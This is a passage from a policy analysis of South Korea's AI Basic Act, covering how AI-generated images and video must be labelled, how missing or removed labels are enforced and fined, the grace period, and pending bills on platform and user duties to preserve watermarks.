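The misuse MSIT has in mind is a serious problem in Korea. Digital Today reports that the police's National Office of Investigation recorded 1,827 deepfake sex crimes and 1,438 arrests from November 2024 to October 2025. Detected cases rose 50.1% from the previous twelve months, and arrests rose 47.8%.

The state-funded Korean Women's Development Institute counted far fewer cases, with 550 in 2024, up from 31 in 2020 (Jung Min-ho, 2026, *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*). The institute's 2024 figure overlaps with the latest police period by only two months, so the totals are not directly comparable. Both series rise steeply, though more reporting by victims and more police work could explain part of the increase. All these figures predate the Act's entry into force in January 2026, so they cannot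 show whether labels affect the crimes.

The labelling rules will probably have only a small effect on sexual deepfakes. Labels work best against harm that depends on people believing a fake, such as panic over a flood that never happened, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it depicts even if every viewer knows that AI made it. The offender is normally a user, who has no duty to label anything and may crop out a logo or run a model at home instead of using a commercial service. A mark can still help investigators if it identifies the service that made an image, because the company's records may then lead to an account.

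The Act is therefore open to the criticism in the Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* that it does not explicitly address sexual and political deepfakes and concentrates on legitimate businesses. But sexual abuse should be punished under criminal law rather than a labelling rule for companies, and criminal law has a gap of its own. Jung Min-ho describes a case in Goyang, near Seoul, in which prosecutors accused a man of sharing AI-generated images of nude women in a Telegram chat room. The man's lawyer argued that the women were virtual, and the court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish whether there were any real victims. A label would not have helped the prosecution, since the defence already said that AI had made the images.

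Democratic Party legislator Huh Young and nine colleagues have proposed closing the gap by amending the law on sexual crimes. A National Assembly subcommittee was reviewing the amendment in August 2026. Anyone who used AI to make or distribute sexually explicit material of a fictional person who could be mistaken for a real one would face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $36,000). Anyone who possessed or watched it would face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. The National Assembly should make clear that an AI label is no defence, because an offender could otherwise argue that nobody would mistake a labelled image for a real person.

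## What happens when a label is missing or removed?

Before MSIT can fine an operator for an unlabelled picture, it must investigate and order the operator to correct the problem. It has generally suspended both steps until at least January 2027. If the operator labelled the picture and a user later removed the label, the Act provides no penalty.

### From a complaint to a fine

Under Article 40, an investigation can begin when the science minister learns of a breach, suspects one or receives a complaint, according to Shin & Kim. Officials can visit the company, examine its records and demand data, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. If they confirm the breach, MSIT can order the company to stop and correct it. A video generator that left out its labels would normally have to add them to new clips, but an order can do little about clips people have already downloaded. The American law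 firm Cooley (2026) adds that MSIT can suspend a service that threatens safety, though a missing label alone would rarely justify that.

Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds:

- ignoring an order from MSIT to correct or stop a breach
- failing to notify users about high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a representative in Korea where the Act requires one

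Cooley also lists refusing an inspection.

A missing label is not on either list. The ground about notifying users covers both high-impact and generative AI, which matches only the advance notice rule in Article 31(1). An operator that never tells users its service runs on AI therefore risks a fine immediately, while one that leaves its pictures unlabelled risks a fine only if it ignores an order. Unlabelled deepfakes probably also lead to a fine only after an ignored order, but Article 31(3) requires "notice or a label" for them, which gives MSIT some room to argue that a missing notice is enough for a fine.

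Some accounts of the fines don't mention that an order comes first. Digital Today reports only that failure to label can lead to a fine. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a Stimson Center paper by Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), uses the example of Grok, the xAI model that could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones in January 2026. Lee writes that the Act would only require a watermark on such pictures and fine xAI up to 30 million won if it was missing. According to more detailed summaries of Article 43, xAI would first have to ignore an order.

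It seems odd to punish a missing notice more readily than a missing label, since a label on a fake video protects far more people than a sentence in the terms of service. One defence is that advance notice is easy to get right, whereas labelling involves borderline cases where a company deserves a chance to correct an honest mistake. That does little to justify leniency towards a company that labels nothing at all, which can wait for an order, comply with it and pay nothing for the months before.

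### The grace period

In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. The suspension now also covers investigations and corrective orders, according to Shin & Kim. Operators must still give notices and add labels during this time, but those that do neither will usually face no official action.

MSIT can still act in exceptional cases of serious social harm. The International Trade Administration gives loss of life and human-rights violations as examples. MSIT could probably use this exception against a service that produces unlabelled sexual images of real people, but is unlikely to use it against a company that forgets to label a cartoon. A realistic clip of a disaster that never happened is a less clear case, and might qualify only if the resulting panic harmed someone.

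The grace period can end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. MSIT does not appear to have announced whether it will end then. In July 2026 Seungmin Lee treated an extension as possible and argued against it. She wanted the ministry to phase in enforcement and raise the penalties.

In October 2025, a legislator named Hwang proposed exempting start-ups from investigations and fines for about three years, Asia Business Daily reported, and at least one legislator wanted to delay the whole Act until January 2029. Companies had worried about investigations from the start. In April 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* warned that a single investigation could cripple an AI start-up, and reported that the government might add exceptions through the decree. The worry is understandable, because even a company with ten employees that had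 done nothing wrong would have to find the records and answer the officials' questions.

### Is enforcement too weak or too strict?

When MSIT published the revised draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry representatives said it would "hinder AI competitiveness" (Sangeun Lee, 2025, *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*). Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, objected that the Act prohibits no uses of AI, while the European Union bans several. His objection is mainly about surveillance and other high-risk systems. The complaint that MSIT has put off the fines is more relevant to labels.

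In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min quotes ministry documents from September 2025 that describe the aim of the grace period as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He calls the maximum fine nominal and expects meaningful oversight of AI to come from Korea's data protection law instead. That law may help someone whose face appears in a deepfake, but it doesn't help viewers deceived by an AI-generated flood scene that shows no real person.

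Seungmin Lee also thinks that a fine of 30 million won means little to most medium-sized and large companies, and contrasts it with the European AI Act's maximum of 35 million euros. The comparison is a little unfair, because that maximum applies to banned practices and the ceiling for breaking the labelling rules is lower. Her main point still holds, because the Korean fine could cost a global provider of image generators less than the engineering work needed to comply.

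Industry's case is stronger for small companies. In a Startup Alliance survey that Seungmin Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply in December 2025, a month before the Act took effect. The survey covered the whole Act, not just labels, and feeling unprepared is not evidence that the rules damage competitiveness. But small companies have the same duties as large ones, often without a lawyer on staff. The many queries to MSIT's help desk suggest that companies want to comply but do not know how.

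Both sides have a point because the maximum fine is the same for every company. It would make sense to link the maximum to revenue and end the grace period for large companies first. MSIT could start enforcement in January 2027 with large image and video services, whose output reaches the most people, and give start-ups longer.

### After the clip leaves the service

Suppose a company's public video generator produces the realistic clip of a flooded Seoul subway station from the earlier example. If the company puts a logo on all 30 seconds of the clip, it has met its labelling duty by the time a user downloads the file.

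A user might remove the logo from an AI-generated clip and post it as news. According to Shin & Kim, there is no legal basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business operator for removing a mark during distribution. Digital Today reports that advice on removing marks is spreading on social media and YouTube. Marks can also disappear by accident when people edit or convert a file, so a missing label does not prove that anyone meant to deceive.

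Other laws may still apply to the user. Seungmin Lee mentions a ban on election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote and a 2025 amendment to the Information and Communications Network Act that penalises the intentional spread of false information. A court might therefore punish the user for the false report about the flood, but a prosecutor would have to prove the deception, which is much harder than showing that someone removed a logo.

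A social platform that then shows the clip to thousands of people does not become an operator by carrying another company's clip. Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology, media and telecoms group at the law firm BKL, told a seminar on 16 November 2026 that social networks and streaming services have no clear duty to keep labels in place (Hong Ji-hoo, *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*, 2026). If the platform's software, rather than the user, had cropped out the logo, the audience would be no better informed, but probably nobody would have broken the Act.

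### Who should protect the label?

Digital Today reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, wants the law to add a "distributor" category that would cover platforms such as YouTube. He also points out that the authorities cannot sanction ordinary users who delete or damage the marks on deepfakes, and suggests a separate legislative review of this.

Park agrees that legislation should state who is responsible for preserving a label, since one company adds it and another has to keep it. But she would put the platforms' duty in a separate law instead of amending the AI Basic Act. That seems better. The Act regulates businesses because they supply AI, and a video platform would have to preserve labels even if it used no AI itself. The duty should also be limited to keeping marks that arrive with a file, because a platform cannot reliably recognise every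 AI-made clip that arrives without one.

Cho In-cheol, a Democratic Party legislator, introduced a bill in 2026 that follows roughly this approach. Digital Today reports that the bill would amend the Information and Communications Network Act to ban people from damaging, forging or altering watermarks when they distribute AI-generated content. AI companies and platforms above a certain size would have to support watermarks and take technical measures against tampering. Violators would face administrative fines of up to 10 million won (about $6,600).

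The ban on forgery is useful because a false AI label can also deceive people, for example if a politician's supporters add one to a genuine recording of a bribe. But the fine is too small to deter a large platform. The bill would also need to define "technical measures" carefully, because no platform can guarantee that a mark will survive everything users do to a file.

A bill proposed by Kim Dae-sik of the People Power Party would amend the AI Basic Act to require operators to insert into the output a code, text or symbols that users can clearly identify. It would also make damaging, forging or altering the mark a crime, with penalties including a fine of up to 20 million won (about $13,000).

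The bill would do more to deter users from removing labels, but operators would probably lose the option of an invisible watermark with a notice at download. Even a cat cartoon might then need a visible caption. Criminal penalties are also excessive for someone who crops out that caption to fit the picture into a birthday card. The National Assembly could instead punish only people who remove a mark to deceive others. As Digital Today describes it, the bill adds no duty for platforms.

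Shin & Kim reported in March 2026 that a narrower bill would amend the Information and Communications Network Act to impose labelling duties on those who publish advertisements. It would cover some businesses that count as users under the AI Basic Act, such as a cosmetics company that runs an advertisement with an AI-generated doctor. The case for the bill is strong, because an advertiser usually knows how it made the advertisement and profits if viewers believe it.

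None of the three bills appears to have become law. According to Lee Kyung-tae in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026), an amendment to the Act that passed in October 2026 dealt with training data. Park was still describing the gap over platforms in November. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill, which Ahn Se-jun describes as dividing the marking duties between developers and service companies, would not close that gap either.

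China already regulates the distribution of AI-generated content as well as its creation, and makes platforms partly responsible for managing it, according to Digital Today. California requires permanent, irreversible labels and free tools that let the public check whether AI made something. Permanence is hard to achieve in practice, but Korea could usefully copy the requirement for free detection tools, because its own rules let operators hide many marks without giving the public a way to find them.

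### What MSIT and the media regulator plan to change

MSIT plans to present its own reform of the Act at a public hearing in December 2026. Hong reports that a study group MSIT set up in March has held 49 meetings on the proposals, and that the central change concerns which businesses the law covers. This could greatly affect labelling, but it is not yet clear whether the new categories will include platforms or professional publishers.

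Any new law on platforms would also have to fit the government's November 2026 framework for avoiding overlapping AI legislation. Ministries are to rely first on the AI Basic Act and other existing laws, and to propose separate legislation where there are gaps, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026). Jo reports that Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public. Cho's bill fits the framework fairly well because it would amend a law that already applies to online services.

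The Korea Media Communications Commission, the media regulator, is preparing a separate AI user protection law. It would cover AI services offered over communications networks, according to Park Jun-ho in *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진* (2026). On 30 November, Kwon Eun-jung, a Gachon University law professor who leads the study group on the law, and others discussed an outline, which Seo Hyo-bin describes in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026).

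The outline divides AI services into four types (generative, conversational, relational and agent services) and varies the duties by type and risk. Companion chatbots, for example, could not use designs that encourage emotional dependence. Companies that engaged in prohibited conduct or ignored corrective orders would face penalties linked to their revenue. These would deter large companies much more than a fine of 30 million won.

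Industry representatives at the discussion feared duplicated rules. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at Wrtn Technologies, wanted the government to consolidate regulation and to try voluntary rules before making new law. An industry body is already drafting a voluntary code for character chatbots that would have companies tell users they are talking to AI. A chatbot company could therefore face similar notice rules under the AI Basic Act and the code, and possibly under the new law.

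Kwon argues that scattered legislation would burden companies without protecting users properly. The outline would give the new law priority on user protection, but adjust its duties for companies that have already taken equivalent measures under another law. That would be a sensible way to treat notices and labels, provided the two regulators agree on what counts as equivalent.

As Seo describes it, the outline would still do little about the flooded-station clip, because all four types are services that provide AI, which excludes a platform that only carries someone else's video. Unless the drafters add a duty to preserve labels, that duty will have to come from Cho's bill or another law on platforms.
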